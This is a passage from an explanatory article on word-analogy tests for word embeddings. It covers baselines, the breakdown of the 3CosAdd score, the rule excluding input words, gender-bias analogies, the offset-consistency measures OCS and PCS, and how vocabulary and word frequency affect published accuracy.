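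Linzen also asked every question backwards, so "debug is to debugging as scream is to ..." becomes "debugging is to debug as screaming is to ...". Accuracy fell by 11 points on average. Reversing a question only changes the sign of the offset, so accuracy must depend on more than how consistent the offsets are. Accuracy was 69% from city to state but 17% from state to city. Many cities share a state, so the offsets of two city–state pairs are unlikely to match, and "California" has several cities that would make a reasonable answer. That doesn't explain the fall from 90% to 53% on the common capitals, since each country has one capital.

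The categories where the reversal lowered 3CosAdd's accuracy most tended to be those where it lowered Only-b's accuracy most (correlation 0.72). The change in Only-b, which doesn't use the offset, therefore predicts much of the change in 3CosAdd, which supposedly depends on it. Linzen recommends that researchers always report Only-b, and possibly Ignore-a, next to the analogy score.

### Three terms in one score

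Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, put this into algebra. Write o_a for the offset a\* − a and o_b for the offset b\* − b, and suppose that all four word vectors have length 1. Leaving out a division that is the same for every candidate, the score of the correct answer is (b + o_a) · b\*. Since b\* is b + o_b, it splits into three terms:

(b + o_a) · b\* = b · b\* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

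The term b · b\* is the within-pair similarity, or how close *king* already is to *queen*. The term o_a · o_b is the similarity of the offsets, which the test is supposed to measure. The term o_a · b compares the example offset with the starting word, and it is the same for every candidate answer because it doesn't contain b\*.

In the toy vocabulary from the previous section, *queen* scored about 0.91, the sum of 0.779 for within-pair similarity, 0.156 for the offsets and −0.029 for the remaining term. Most of the score comes from within-pair similarity, which does not involve *man* or *woman*.

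Real vectors behave similarly. Fournier and colleagues computed the three terms for all 40 BATS relations, using the skip-gram vectors that Google trained on news text. In every relation, within-pair similarity was large and the offset term was positive, though almost always smaller.

The similarity between the two words in a pair is somewhat relevant to an analogy. If *Paris* differs from *France* mainly in being a capital, the two words should be similar in other respects. But they can be similar for many reasons, so similarity alone doesn't show that the vectors represent the relation between a country and its capital.

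### What happens when the input words are allowed

The same algebra explains why the test has to exclude the input words as answers. When Linzen allowed them, the nearest word to b + a\* − a was b in 93% of cases, a\* in 5%, and never a.

Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, ran the comparison with publicly available GloVe vectors of several sizes. These are the results on the Google set:

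| Numbers per vector | Input words forbidden | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 33.5% |
| 300 | 71.9% | 19.4% |

Of the three vector sizes, the largest scores highest under the standard rule and lowest when the program may return any word, including the input words. On the MSR set, the accuracy of the 300-dimensional vectors fell from 61.6% to 11.9%. On the Google set, b made up 99% of the input words that the program wrongly returned.

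Schluter concludes that a and a\* are often so close together that the offset between them is almost zero. Fournier and colleagues disagree because they found that the offsets in a relation have similar lengths, so if o_b is long enough to lead from b to b\*, then o_a should be too. In their word2vec vectors, an offset is about as long as b.

Their alternative follows from comparing two scores. If b is a candidate, it scores 1 + o_a · b. Subtracting this from the score of b\* leaves

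o_a · o_b − (1 − b · b\*)

The correct answer, b\*, scores higher than b only if the similarity of the offsets exceeds the cosine distance between b and b\*. In the toy vocabulary, the similarity is 0.156 and the distance is 0.221, so *king* scores higher than *queen*.

For vectors of length 1, that cosine distance is half the squared length of o_b. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition becomes simple: the cosine between them must be greater than 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. In the word2vec vectors, the average cosine between offsets is about 0.30 for inflection, the most regular type of relation in BATS. The offsets do point in related directions, just not closely enough to overcome the head start that b has. (The toy vocabulary fails for a different reason. Its offsets are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.83, but the one from *man* to *woman* is less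 than half as long as the one from *king* to *queen*.)

As Linzen notes, a person solving an analogy would also rule out the three given words. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to get good answers, but it makes accuracy a less direct measure of how the vectors are arranged, because part of the score comes from the exclusion.

Schluter also objects to the usual practice of scaling every vector to length 1. The 300-dimensional GloVe vectors have an average length of about 5, and without the scaling their score on the Google test drops from 71.9% to 65.3%. Another objection is to the common diagrams in which lines from countries to their capitals run side by side. These diagrams use principal component analysis, which flattens the vectors onto the two directions in which they vary most. If countries form one cluster and capitals another, a plane through both clusters will show roughly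 parallel lines whether or not each country is joined to the right capital.

### "Man is to doctor as woman is to ..."

The rule against input words had its most visible effect in research on gender bias. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) takes its title from an analogy produced with the Google News vectors. The researchers also generated analogies automatically by searching for word pairs whose offset was similar in direction to the offset between *she* and *he*, and whose words were at most a distance of 1 apart. Ten crowd workers judged each pair. At least half saw a stereotype in pairs such as *sewing : carpentry* and *nurse : surgeon*, while *queen : king* and *sister : brother* were among the pairs judged appropriate.

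Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, point out that the usual software could never have answered "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", because *doctor* is an input word. They changed the code to allow it and ran well-known examples on the same vectors with 3CosAdd:

| Question | Input words forbidden | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
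| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

3CosMul gave the same six answers. The often-repeated answer *nurse* comes from the question with *he* and *she*, not the one with *man* and *woman*. In the 2019 version of the paper, Nissim and colleagues add that the ten best answers for *man* and *woman* include *obstetrician* and *midwife*, whose patients are women. The offset may therefore reflect who the patients are as well as who does the job. The same vectors complete "man is to doctor as dog is to ..." with *veterinarian*.

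It also matters which answers researchers choose to report. Nissim and colleagues examined a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious stereotypes. In the first version, Manzini's team had accidentally swapped two input words. They reported that black is to criminal as caucasian is to police, when the program had returned the reverse, yet their examples still seemed to show the expected bias. Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the results in later versions with 3CosAdd, and found one reported answer at position 212 of the program's list, on average, and another at position 7,172.

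This is a strong objection to the examples, but it doesn't show that the vectors are free of bias. When input words are allowed, 3CosAdd usually returns one of them even when it is plainly wrong, as in "man is to king as woman is to king", so the answer *doctor* is as uninformative as its absence when input words are excluded. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases, and argue only that analogies are a poor way to detect them.

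The other evidence from Bolukbasi and colleagues doesn't depend on forbidden answers. They placed occupations along the direction from *she* to *he* and found *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* at the *she* end and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* at the *he* end. How often the words occur together doesn't alone explain the position of *nurse*, since "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse". Researchers still disagree about how much such measurements reflect stereotypes in the text and how much they reflect the training method or noise.

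The documentation for Responsibly, a toolkit for checking word vectors for bias, mentions this criticism. Its *Demo* guide displays a warning about the paper by Nissim and colleagues in its explanation of how to generate analogies along the gender direction.

### Close targets are easier to hit

If within-pair similarity accounts for most of the score, accuracy should fall as b\* gets further from b. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) tested this in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, using the 98,000 BATS questions and published GloVe and word2vec vectors. They grouped the questions by how similar b and b\* are and calculated the accuracy for each group, then did the same for other pairs of words in the question.

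Accuracy rose with similarity in almost every comparison. In nearly 40% of the questions that 3CosAdd solved with GloVe, b and b\* were within ten places of each other in a ranking of nearest words. In more than 40% of the questions it tended to fail, they were over 90 places apart. With GloVe, accuracy was 59% on inflection questions but only 8% on derivation questions, where a change such as *govern : government* alters the word's part of speech and therefore the contexts in which it appears. The accuracy of 3CosMul and LRCos depended on distance in the same way.

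The exception was that accuracy fell when a\* and b\* were almost identical. Rogers and colleagues trace this to the ban on input words. In "snow is to white as sugar is to ...", the right answer is *white*, which the ban rules out. The ban also affects relations such as country and language. This probably explains why, in Fournier and colleagues, allowing the input words cut word2vec's accuracy on inflection from 68.6% to 9.9% but left its accuracy on encyclopedic relations almost unchanged, at 20.3% compared with 19.8%.

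Accuracy depends on the example pair as well as on distance. Rogers and colleagues kept the target pair *marry : remarry* fixed and changed only the example pair, using ten verbs that take the prefix *re-*. Only *apply : reapply* produced *remarry*. *Tell : retell* produced *betrothed*, which scored 0.51 to 0.49 for *remarry*, and *appear : reappear* produced *marries*, which scored 0.65 to 0.55. Since the distance from *marry* to *remarry* never changed, the offsets of the example pairs must differ, even for a prefix with such a regular meaning.

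In their view, better training text wouldn't remove this irregularity, because relations between words are a matter of degree. No set of vectors could place every word close to all the words related to it either, since each word takes part in hundreds of relations. On this account, an analogy score shows whether the vectors happen to keep related words close together for the relations chosen for the test.

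### How much the example pair adds

Linzen's baselines separate how much of the accuracy comes from closeness to b and how much comes from the offset. *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (Montalvão, 2022) does the same in bits. It treats each question as a guessing game with two hints, that the answer is close to b and that it lies in the direction of a\* − a. Each bit halves the number of equally likely answers, so finding one word among the 400,000 in the GloVe vocabulary takes about 18.6 bits.

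Montalvão doesn't simply count right and wrong answers. The method looks at the position of the correct word in the program's ranking and estimates how many words were effectively still in contention. From this it derives a "soft accuracy", the chance of picking the right word from that group, first with closeness alone and then with the offset added. Here are some of the results for 300-number GloVe vectors:

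| Questions | Soft accuracy, closeness only | Soft accuracy, both hints | Bits from closeness | Bits from the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: plural noun | 42.4% | 59.5% | 17.4 | 0.5 |
| Google: nationality adjective | 29.5% | 68.8% | 16.8 | 1.2 |
| Google: superlative | 1.3% | 46.6% | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| BATS: inflection | 7.5% | 27.3% | 14.9 | 1.9 |
| BATS: derivation | 0.2% | 0.4% | 9.6 | 0.9 |
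| BATS: encyclopedic | 0.4% | 2.0% | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| BATS: lexicographic | 0.7% | 0.3% | 11.4 | −1.0 |

Closeness supplies an average of 15.3 bits on the Google questions, and the offset supplies 1.8. Plurals and superlatives are again at opposite ends of the range, as they were with Linzen's skip-gram vectors. On the lexicographic relations, the offset doubles the number of candidate words, so a program would do better to ignore the example pair.

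Montalvão argues that accuracy exaggerates the role of the offset. For nationality adjectives, closeness to b narrows 400,000 words to about four and the offset then narrows those to about two, yet the offset more than doubles the accuracy. Counting in bits, where each halving of the candidates is one bit, is also biased. Adding 400,000 rare words far from b would give closeness one more bit and the offset none, although the questions would be no harder in practice. For someone who needs the right word, narrowing four candidates to two may well be the step that matters.

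### Comparing true pairs with shuffled pairs

The baselines and the bits show how much accuracy depends on the offset, but not directly whether a relation's offsets are parallel. Fournier and colleagues propose two measures of this that leave out the vocabulary search, so within-pair similarity doesn't count toward the score.

The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of all the pairs in a relation:

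OCS = (1 / (N(N − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ oᵢ · oⱼ

Here N is the number of pairs and each offset oᵢ is scaled to length 1. If all the offsets point the same way, the OCS is 1.

A high OCS can still be misleading. Suppose country names form one cluster and capital names another. Every offset from a country to a capital then points from the first cluster towards the second, including the offset from *France* to *Beijing*. The vectors separate countries from capitals, but they may not contain a consistent offset from each country to its own capital.

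The pairing consistency score (PCS) tests for that step by using shuffled pairs as a control. It works as follows:

1. Take the true pairs of a relation and compute the cosine between every two offsets. Fifty pairs give 1,225 cosines.
2. Keep the first words in place and shuffle the second words, so that *France* might go with *Beijing* and *China* with *Ottawa*. Compute the same cosines for the shuffled pairs.
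3. Measure how well the two groups of cosines can be told apart. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen cosine from the true pairs is higher than one from the shuffled pairs.
4. Repeat with 50 different shuffles and average the results.

A PCS of 1 means that true offsets are always more parallel than shuffled ones. A PCS of 0.5 means that it makes no difference which country goes with which capital. These are the results for the word2vec vectors, with the standard 3CosAdd accuracy for comparison:

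| Relation type | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | .295 | .111 | .851 | 68.6% |
| Derivation | .156 | .088 | .679 | 15.8% |
| Encyclopedic | .198 | .170 | .559 | 19.8% |
| Lexicographic | .031 | .015 | .539 | 6.3% |

For inflection, shuffling removes more than half of the concentration, and the PCS is far above chance. For encyclopedic relations, the shuffled pairs keep 86% of the concentration, so most of the agreement between those offsets comes from the general difference between the two kinds of word rather than from matching the right words.

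Fournier and colleagues also made meaningless pairs by randomly matching the first words of one relation with the second words of another. Among encyclopedic relations, these pairs had an OCS of .260, higher than that of the true pairs. The OCS fell to zero only when both words in every pair were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. The PCS stayed at about 0.5 in all the random sets, as expected.

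Accuracy and PCS therefore rank the relation types differently. Word2vec scores slightly higher on encyclopedic relations than on derivation by accuracy, but clearly lower by PCS. Montalvão's measure in bits gives the same order as accuracy, with 2.4 bits for the offset on encyclopedic relations and 0.9 on derivation.

The results are consistent once finding the right kind of word is separated from choosing among those words by similarity. For "France is to Paris as China is to ...", an offset that leads only to capitals in general can still produce the right answer, because *Beijing* is the capital closest to *China*. LRCos explicitly combines the same two things, the kind of word and similarity. PCS gives no credit for such an offset, because it measures whether the offset also distinguishes the right capital from the wrong ones.

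PCS also has limits. It compares directions and ignores distances, so the program can still pick the wrong word for a relation with a high PCS. As Montalvão notes, its distance from 0.5 doesn't translate into a gain in accuracy. A simpler alternative is to average the cosine between each offset and the mean offset, but this overstates how parallel the offsets are. By the formula in Fournier and colleagues, with 50 pairs, offsets with an OCS of zero still score 0.14, and an OCS of .295 becomes 0.56. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) adopts PCS and warns that this average reaches its maximum of 1 when all the vectors collapse onto a single point.

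### A flawed test and a real regularity

The critics agree that accuracy is a poor measure of parallel offsets, but they draw different conclusions about the vectors. Schluter, who is more sceptical, argues that the way word vectors are trained gives no reason to expect analogies at all. Training groups similar words together, but swapping the vectors of *Dane* and *Frenchman* would leave the average similarity among nationality words unchanged and still break the analogies that involve them. On this view, any analogies that do hold are largely a matter of chance.

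The argument is right about similarity scores but overstated about training. *Dane* and *Frenchman* appear in partly different contexts, so swapping their vectors would make the model worse at predicting the words around them. Shuffling the pairs, which is very close to Schluter's swap, tests whether that difference is enough to line up the offsets. If analogies held by chance, true and shuffled pairs would have equally parallel offsets. For word2vec, the PCS of .851 for inflection rules that out, and the .679 for derivation is also well above chance. The evidence is much weaker for encyclopedic relations (.559) and lexicographic relations (.539).

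Fournier and colleagues conclude that the regularities are real but the test measures them poorly, and they recommend replacing it with PCS. That seems the better interpretation, as long as the results are broken down by relation. Capitals are a standard example of parallel offsets, but a misleading one, because they belong to a type of relation in which true pairs are barely more parallel than shuffled ones.

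Liu and colleagues had 390 participants rate, from 1 to 7, how well the second pair of an analogy matched the first. Some answers came from people and others from six large language models. The researchers then measured the cosine between the two offsets in GloVe vectors and, separately, the similarity between b and the answer. The more the models' answers exceeded people's in offset similarity, the larger the models' lead in the ratings (a standardised coefficient of 0.21). Greater similarity to b went with a slightly smaller lead (−0.10).

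Offset similarity is the part of the score that tracks what people consider a good analogy, though it usually counts for less in the test. It does so only weakly, with a correlation of 0.19 between offset similarity and rating across individual answers. Similarity to b was still better than the parallelogram at predicting which answers people and models gave over the whole range of responses.

Recent work addresses this criticism to varying degrees. The scoring methods used by Mahajan and colleagues include two rules based only on similarity, like Linzen's baselines. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) examines the offsets directly, using vectors from inside language models to test whether the offset between *Athens* and *Greece* equals the offset between *Beijing* and *China*.

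*[b] = [d]* (2026), which applies the parallelogram to speech sounds, describes tests of offsets as more robust but relies mainly on the older kind of test. It does so because far fewer pairs of sounds share a feature such as voicing than pairs of words share a relation. Comparing offsets directly would have left 36 usable analogies out of 236 in one collection of recordings and 112 out of 468 in another.

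## How vocabulary and word frequency change the score

A program can answer only with words that have vectors, and it can attempt only questions whose four words all have them. Researchers usually leave out words that are rare in the training text. Levy and Goldberg dropped words with fewer than 100 occurrences and kept 189,533. For their 2024 vectors, Carlson and colleagues set the limit at 20 and kept 1,291,146. As a result, two sets of vectors can be scored on different questions and against different numbers of wrong candidates.

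### Questions with unknown words

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 300 of them contain a word that isn't in a model's vocabulary. The model answers 420 of the other 700 correctly. Its accuracy is 60% if the researcher skips the 300 questions and 42% if they count as wrong. A second model, whose vocabulary includes every word in the test, answers 500 questions correctly and scores 50%, so which model ranks higher depends on how the researcher treats the missing words.

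A few missing words can remove many questions from an analogy test. A BATS relation has 50 word pairs, which give 50 × 49 = 2,450 questions. If eight of the pairs contain a word missing from the embedding's vocabulary, the remaining 42 pairs give 42 × 41 = 1,722 questions, so losing 16% of the pairs removes 30% of the questions.

Evaluations differ in how they treat questions with unknown words. *Swivel* (Shazeer, Doherty and colleagues, 2016) counted them as wrong. Levy and Goldberg removed them, leaving out 286 of the 19,544 Google questions and 882 of the 8,000 MSR questions. Their skip-gram vectors scored 59.1% on MSR with 3CosMul, but would have scored 52.6% if the missing questions had counted as errors. On the Google set, the same change would lower the score by only one point. Skipping also favours small vocabularies because it removes questions with rare words, which tend to have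 the worst vectors.

Mikolov and colleagues at Google published scores that show the size of the vocabulary effect but not its cause. They trained 300-dimensional vectors on 783 million words with CBOW, a relative of skip-gram that predicts a word from its neighbours. Accuracy was 45.9% when they limited the vocabulary and the questions to the 30,000 most frequent words, and 36.1% on the full set.

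The score may have risen because the program had fewer wrong words to choose from, but the questions also changed. On the full set, these vectors solved 53.1% of the syntactic questions and 15.5% of the semantic ones. The semantic questions include words such as *Astana* and *kwanza*, which are unlikely to be among the 30,000 most frequent, so the shorter test probably had a larger share of syntactic questions. If that share rose from 55% to 81%, accuracy would reach 45.9% without any question becoming easier.

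Adding words to the vocabulary may not lower accuracy much by itself. The 2014 GloVe vectors, trained on six billion words, cover 400,000 words according to the Stanford NLP Group, and the 2024 vectors cover more than three times as many. With 300 numbers per word, Carlson and colleagues measured 71.7% for the old vectors and 71.8% for the new ones on the Google set. With 100 numbers, the new vectors scored 3 points lower on the Google set and 6 points lower on MSR. The training text also changed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results show no sign that adding many rare words does much harm to the accuracy of long vectors.

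Two sets of vectors can also have nearly equal totals while differing on many questions. The old 50-dimensional vectors solved about 1,100 questions that the new ones missed, and missed about 900 that the new ones solved. Roughly half of these questions were about geography. The new vectors completed "Cairo is to Egypt as Bern is to ..." correctly but failed when the example pair was *Kabul* and *Afghanistan*. In many of the rest, the wrong answer was a near-synonym of the listed one, such as *cooler* for *colder*.

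### One method, scores from 19% to 75%

Published scores for GloVe on the Google set range from 18.9% to 75.0%. Pennington and colleagues, who introduced GloVe, report the highest score. The wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics lists 56.9% from *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, 2015). *How Can BERT Help Lexical Semantics Tasks?* (Wang, Cui and Zhang, 2019) reports 45.3%, and *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports 18.9%. The table also gives skip-gram's score where the same source tested it on the same text.

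| Source | Training text | Other settings | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennington and colleagues | 42 billion words | 300 numbers | 75.0% | |
| Pennington and colleagues | 6 billion words | 300 numbers | 71.7% | 69.1% |
| Shazeer and colleagues | 3.3 billion words | 300 numbers, window of 10, unknown words wrong | 71.6% | 69.2% |
| Pennington and colleagues | 1.6 billion words | 300 numbers | 70.3% | |
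| Levy and colleagues | 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia | window of 2 | 56.9% | 67.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.1 billion words of Wikipedia | 300 numbers, window of 5 | 45.3% | 43.5% |
| Ethayarajh | not given | not given | 18.9% | |

The amount of training text explains only a small part of the difference in scores. In Pennington and colleagues' experiments, increasing the text from 1.6 billion to 42 billion words added less than 5 points, while increasing the vectors from 100 to 300 dimensions added 10. Levy and colleagues used almost as much text as the 1.6-billion-word run but scored 13 points lower.

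The clearest documented difference in their case is the narrow window of two words on either side. They also replaced GloVe's distance weighting with word2vec's. GloVe counts a word three places away as a third of an occurrence, whereas word2vec with a window of 5 counts it, on average, as three fifths. But in a window of 2, both schemes give the nearer word a weight of 1 and the farther one a half, so this change can't explain the 56.9%. They conclude more broadly that adjusting a single setting often improves results more than switching to a better algorithm or a larger corpus.

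Wang and colleagues' GloVe score is harder to explain. Their window was wider than Levy and colleagues' and their corpus only somewhat smaller, yet GloVe scored 12 points lower. Skip-gram also did badly, which suggests a cause common to both methods. It may be the text, since they kept only sentences of 10 to 40 words. It may also be the vocabulary or the treatment of unknown words, for which they give no details.

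Ethayarajh's 18.9% comes from a comparison with contextual models. The study takes its words from a sentence-similarity dataset and leaves out those that appear in fewer than five contexts. If the GloVe vocabulary was limited to the same words and questions with unknown words were counted as errors, the score would be very low. For example, if the vocabulary covered about 26% of the questions, vectors that answered 71.7% of those correctly would score 18.9% overall.

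Two other results fit this explanation. On MSR, which tests only word forms and has no questions about capitals or currencies, Ethayarajh's GloVe score is 31.2%, about half of the 61.4% that Carlson and colleagues measured for the 300-dimensional 2014 vectors. On the Google set, his score is only about a quarter of theirs. The two studies also appear to have used the same evaluation software, and even the 50-dimensional 2014 vectors scored 46.2% in Carlson and colleagues' test. The explanation remains a guess because Ethayarajh doesn't state the list of candidates or the rule for unknown words.

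The last two columns of the table matter more for choosing a method. GloVe leads skip-gram by 2 to 3 points in three of the comparisons and trails it by 11 in the fourth. Because scores for the same method can differ by 25 points between papers, comparing a GloVe score from one paper with a skip-gram score from another gives almost no evidence about which method is better.

Training details can also be misreported when scores are copied. The Association for Computational Linguistics wiki lists a six-billion-word corpus for two early results from Mikolov and colleagues, skip-gram with 55% semantic and 59% syntactic accuracy and CBOW with 24% and 64%. According to their paper, those vectors were trained on 320 million words with a vocabulary of 82,000.

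### Accuracy on rare and common words

Shazeer and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on word frequency. They trained skip-gram, GloVe and their own method, Swivel, on the same text with the same vocabulary of 397,312 words. They then sorted the Google and MSR questions by the average frequency of the four words in each question, divided them into groups of at least 100, and computed the accuracy for each group.

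GloVe did worse than skip-gram on rare words and better on common ones. Swivel did better than skip-gram at every frequency, and worse than GloVe only on the most frequent words. All the methods did poorly on extremely common words. Shazeer and colleagues suggest that words like *man* and *time* appear in so many contexts, with so many shades of meaning, that a single point can't represent them well.

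These curves use the average frequency of a question's four words, which mostly reflects the most frequent word, so a question with one very common word and three rare ones lands among the common questions. Frequency probably also varies with the type of relation, since a capital like *Astana* or a currency like *kwanza* is likely to be much rarer in most texts than a verb like *walk*. Part of the apparent frequency effect may therefore be a difference between relations.

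There is a good reason for GloVe's weakness on rare words, though. GloVe learns only from pairs of words that occur together at least once, and it gives a pair that occurs together x times the weight

f(x) = (x / 100)^(3/4), up to a maximum of 1

In training, GloVe gives a pair of words seen together once a weight of 0.03, a pair seen ten times 0.18, and any pair seen 100 times or more a weight of 1. Pairs never seen together make up 75% to 95% of its co-occurrence table and have no weight. Shazeer and colleagues point out that nothing therefore prevents GloVe from placing two unrelated rare words close together. Skip-gram avoids this through negative sampling, which trains the model to tell a word's real neighbours from a few words drawn at random.

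The nearest neighbours of *bootblack*, one of the rarest words in the vocabulary, show the effect. Skip-gram returns *shoeshiner*, *newsboy* and *shoeshine*, while GloVe returns *redbull*, *240* and *align=middle*.

Count vectors have the opposite problem, since PMI exaggerates rare events. Suppose a text has a million pairs of neighbouring words, and one word takes part in 1,000 of them. A context word that occurs once, next to this word, has a PMI of log(1,000), or 6.9. A context word that occurs 10,000 times, 100 of them next to this word, has a PMI of log(10), or 2.3. The single co-occurrence, which may be chance, gets three times the weight of the hundred. Levy and colleagues reduce this bias by raising the counts of context words to the power 0.75 before computing their probabilities, which lowers the PMI of rare context words. This improved their results by more than 3 points per task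 on average.

Even when both words in a pair are common, they may rarely occur together. Currency questions have low scores in almost every study, and *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) attributes this to how rarely a country and its currency occur together in Wikipedia, a median of only 19 times. Five more or five fewer occurrences would change that count by about a quarter.

More recent work on frequency has mostly looked at other tasks. *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* (2023) has BERT decide whether two given pairs form an analogy, which involves no search through a vocabulary. It reports results separately for questions with and without a word that BERT has to split into pieces, which generally means that the word occurred fewer than 10,000 times in training. Such words made up under 10% of one analogy collection and almost 30% of another, the SAT questions.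 Before extra training, BERT tended to classify non-analogies as analogies when all the words were familiar.

### Frequency inside the vectors

Accuracy varies with frequency partly because a word's vector depends on how common the word is. *FRAGE* (2018) found that in trained models, the vectors of rare words stay near the origin, where training starts them, while those of popular words move far away. The standard test scales every vector to length 1, so these differences in length do no direct harm, and direction matters more.

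*Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) isolated the effect of frequency by creating artificial versions of a word, each half as frequent as the one before, down to a minimum of 128 occurrences. The direction of the vector changed gradually as the frequency fell. The same change occurred for artificial words whose neighbours carried no information about meaning, so frequency itself must be the cause. The offset between a common word and a rare one therefore probably reflects their difference in frequency as well as the relation between them. Two pairs with the same relation but different frequency gaps would then have less parallel offsets.

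Frequency also affects which words end up as neighbours. *FRAGE* reports that more than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words are also rare, but it counts 80% of the vocabulary as rare, so neighbours picked at random would be rare 80% of the time. Its observation that these neighbours are usually unrelated in meaning to the rare words is better evidence. If rare words are mostly near other rare words, they seldom compete for the answers to questions about common ones, which would explain why tripling the GloVe vocabulary lowered the score so little.

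Frequency bias takes a different form in contextual models. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) compared BERT's vectors for the same word in two sentences and found that their cosine falls as the word becomes more frequent, even after controlling for its number of senses. For common words, cosine underestimated similarity as people judged it. Any analogy rule that ranks such vectors by cosine has the same bias.

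### Correcting for frequency

The most widely used correction happens before training. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced subsampling, which randomly deletes occurrences of frequent words from the text. If a word makes up a share f of the text, the program deletes each occurrence with probability

1 − √(t / f), with t usually 0.00001

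If *the* makes up 5% of a text, the program deletes 98.6% of its occurrences. Words with a share of t or less all stay. (The released word2vec code uses a slightly different formula, as Levy and colleagues noticed. For a word that makes up one in every 10,000 words, the published formula deletes 68% of the occurrences and the code 58%.)

"Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality" (2013) tested 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors on the Google questions and a new set of 3,218 questions about phrases, such as *Montreal : Montreal Canadiens :: Toronto : Toronto Maple Leafs*. The first two rows use negative sampling with 5 or 15 random words. The third uses hierarchical softmax, another shortcut, which predicts a word through a series of yes-or-no choices.

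| Training | Semantic, without → with subsampling | Syntactic | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 random words | 54% → 58% | 63% → 61% | 24% → 27% |
| 15 random words | 58% → 61% | 63% → 61% | 27% → 42% |
| Hierarchical softmax | 40% → 59% | 53% → 52% | 19% → 47% |

Subsampling improves accuracy on analogies about meaning and slightly reduces it on analogies about word form. The reduction fits Levy and Goldberg's account of verbs, since subsampling deletes very common words such as *will* and *is*, which help to mark a verb's form. The two effects can cancel out in the total, which was 61% both with and without subsampling when training used 15 random words. Phrases, which are rarer than single words, gain the most from subsampling.

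Other corrections work on the finished vectors. Ethayarajh cites 2018 work by Mu and colleagues, who improved results on several language tasks by subtracting the average of all word vectors from each one. In analogy tests, this leaves every offset a\* − a unchanged because the average cancels out, but it changes the cosines used to rank candidates. Accuracy can therefore rise or fall even though the raw offsets are no more parallel than before.

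Removing a dominant direction, one along which the whole vocabulary varies strongly, also changes the offsets. If the direction mostly reflects word frequency, removing it takes out the part of an offset that comes from one word being rarer than the other. If it also carries part of the relation between the words, that part is lost too. *FRAGE* instead reduces the effect of frequency during training. It trains a second model to tell rare words from popular ones by their vectors, and adjusts the vectors to make that harder.

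### The same wrong answer again and again

In Levy and Goldberg's results, many errors come from a few words that the program returns repeatedly. With skip-gram vectors, *Fresno* was the wrong answer to 82 city-in-state questions, about 8% of the errors in that category. These questions ask for a state, as in "Chicago is to Illinois as Stockton is to ...", but *Fresno*, like *Stockton*, is a city in California. This looks like the *Mosul* error on a larger scale, with closeness to b outweighing everything else.

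Levy and Goldberg call an error a default error if the same wrong word appears at least ten times in one relation. By that definition, default errors make up 39% of the skip-gram errors and 49% of the count-vector errors under 3CosMul. These are some of the most common:

| Relation | Wrong answer | Skip-gram | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | who | 0 | 138 |
| City in state | Fresno | 82 | 24 |
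| City in state | Smith | 1 | 61 |
| Past tense | and | 0 | 49 |
| Man–woman | daughter | 8 | 47 |
| Currency | currency | 5 | 40 |
| Nationality adjective | Slovak | 39 | 39 |
| Comparative | higher | 34 | 35 |

Most of these words are at least of the right kind. The exceptions are *who* and *and*, which cause errors only with the count vectors, where very frequent words are hubs, close to a great many others. Skip-gram may avoid these errors because of subsampling, which Levy and Goldberg applied to its vectors.

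They attribute skip-gram's lead on verbs to these hubs, which is mostly right for the past tense. *Who* and *and* cause 187 errors there, or 12% of the questions. Answering these correctly would have raised the count vectors' accuracy from 48.9% to 60.8%, still 5 points below skip-gram. For third-person verbs, correcting the errors caused by *is*, *and*, *that* and *who* would close a little over half of the gap.

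Default errors also make the score depend on which words are in the vocabulary, not just how many. Deleting *who* from the candidates would remove 138 wrong answers, while deleting 100,000 rare words might change nothing.

### What a comparable score needs

To compare two analogy scores, a reader needs to know:

- how many questions the program attempted, out of how many, and whether the rest counted as wrong. With these numbers, anyone can convert one convention into the other.
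- the number of candidate words, the minimum frequency and the treatment of capital letters. Stanford's GloVe vectors from six billion words are all in lower case, and those from 840 billion words aren't. A program that looks up *Athens* in a lower-case list finds nothing.
- the training text and its size, the window, the length of the vectors, the subsampling threshold and any later processing, such as subtracting the average. GloVe's final vectors also add together two vectors that the method learns for each word, one as a word and one as a context, and a researcher who leaves out the second will get a different score.
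- the rule that picks the answer, and whether it may return input words.
- the accuracy for each relation, ideally with the most frequent wrong answers, since a single hub word can decide a category.

The fairest way to compare two sets of vectors with different vocabularies is to limit both the questions and the candidate answers to words that both vocabularies contain. The resulting scores are specific to that pair of models and will usually be higher than the models would get on the full test, because the excluded words are mostly rare.

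## Why related word pairs have similar offsets

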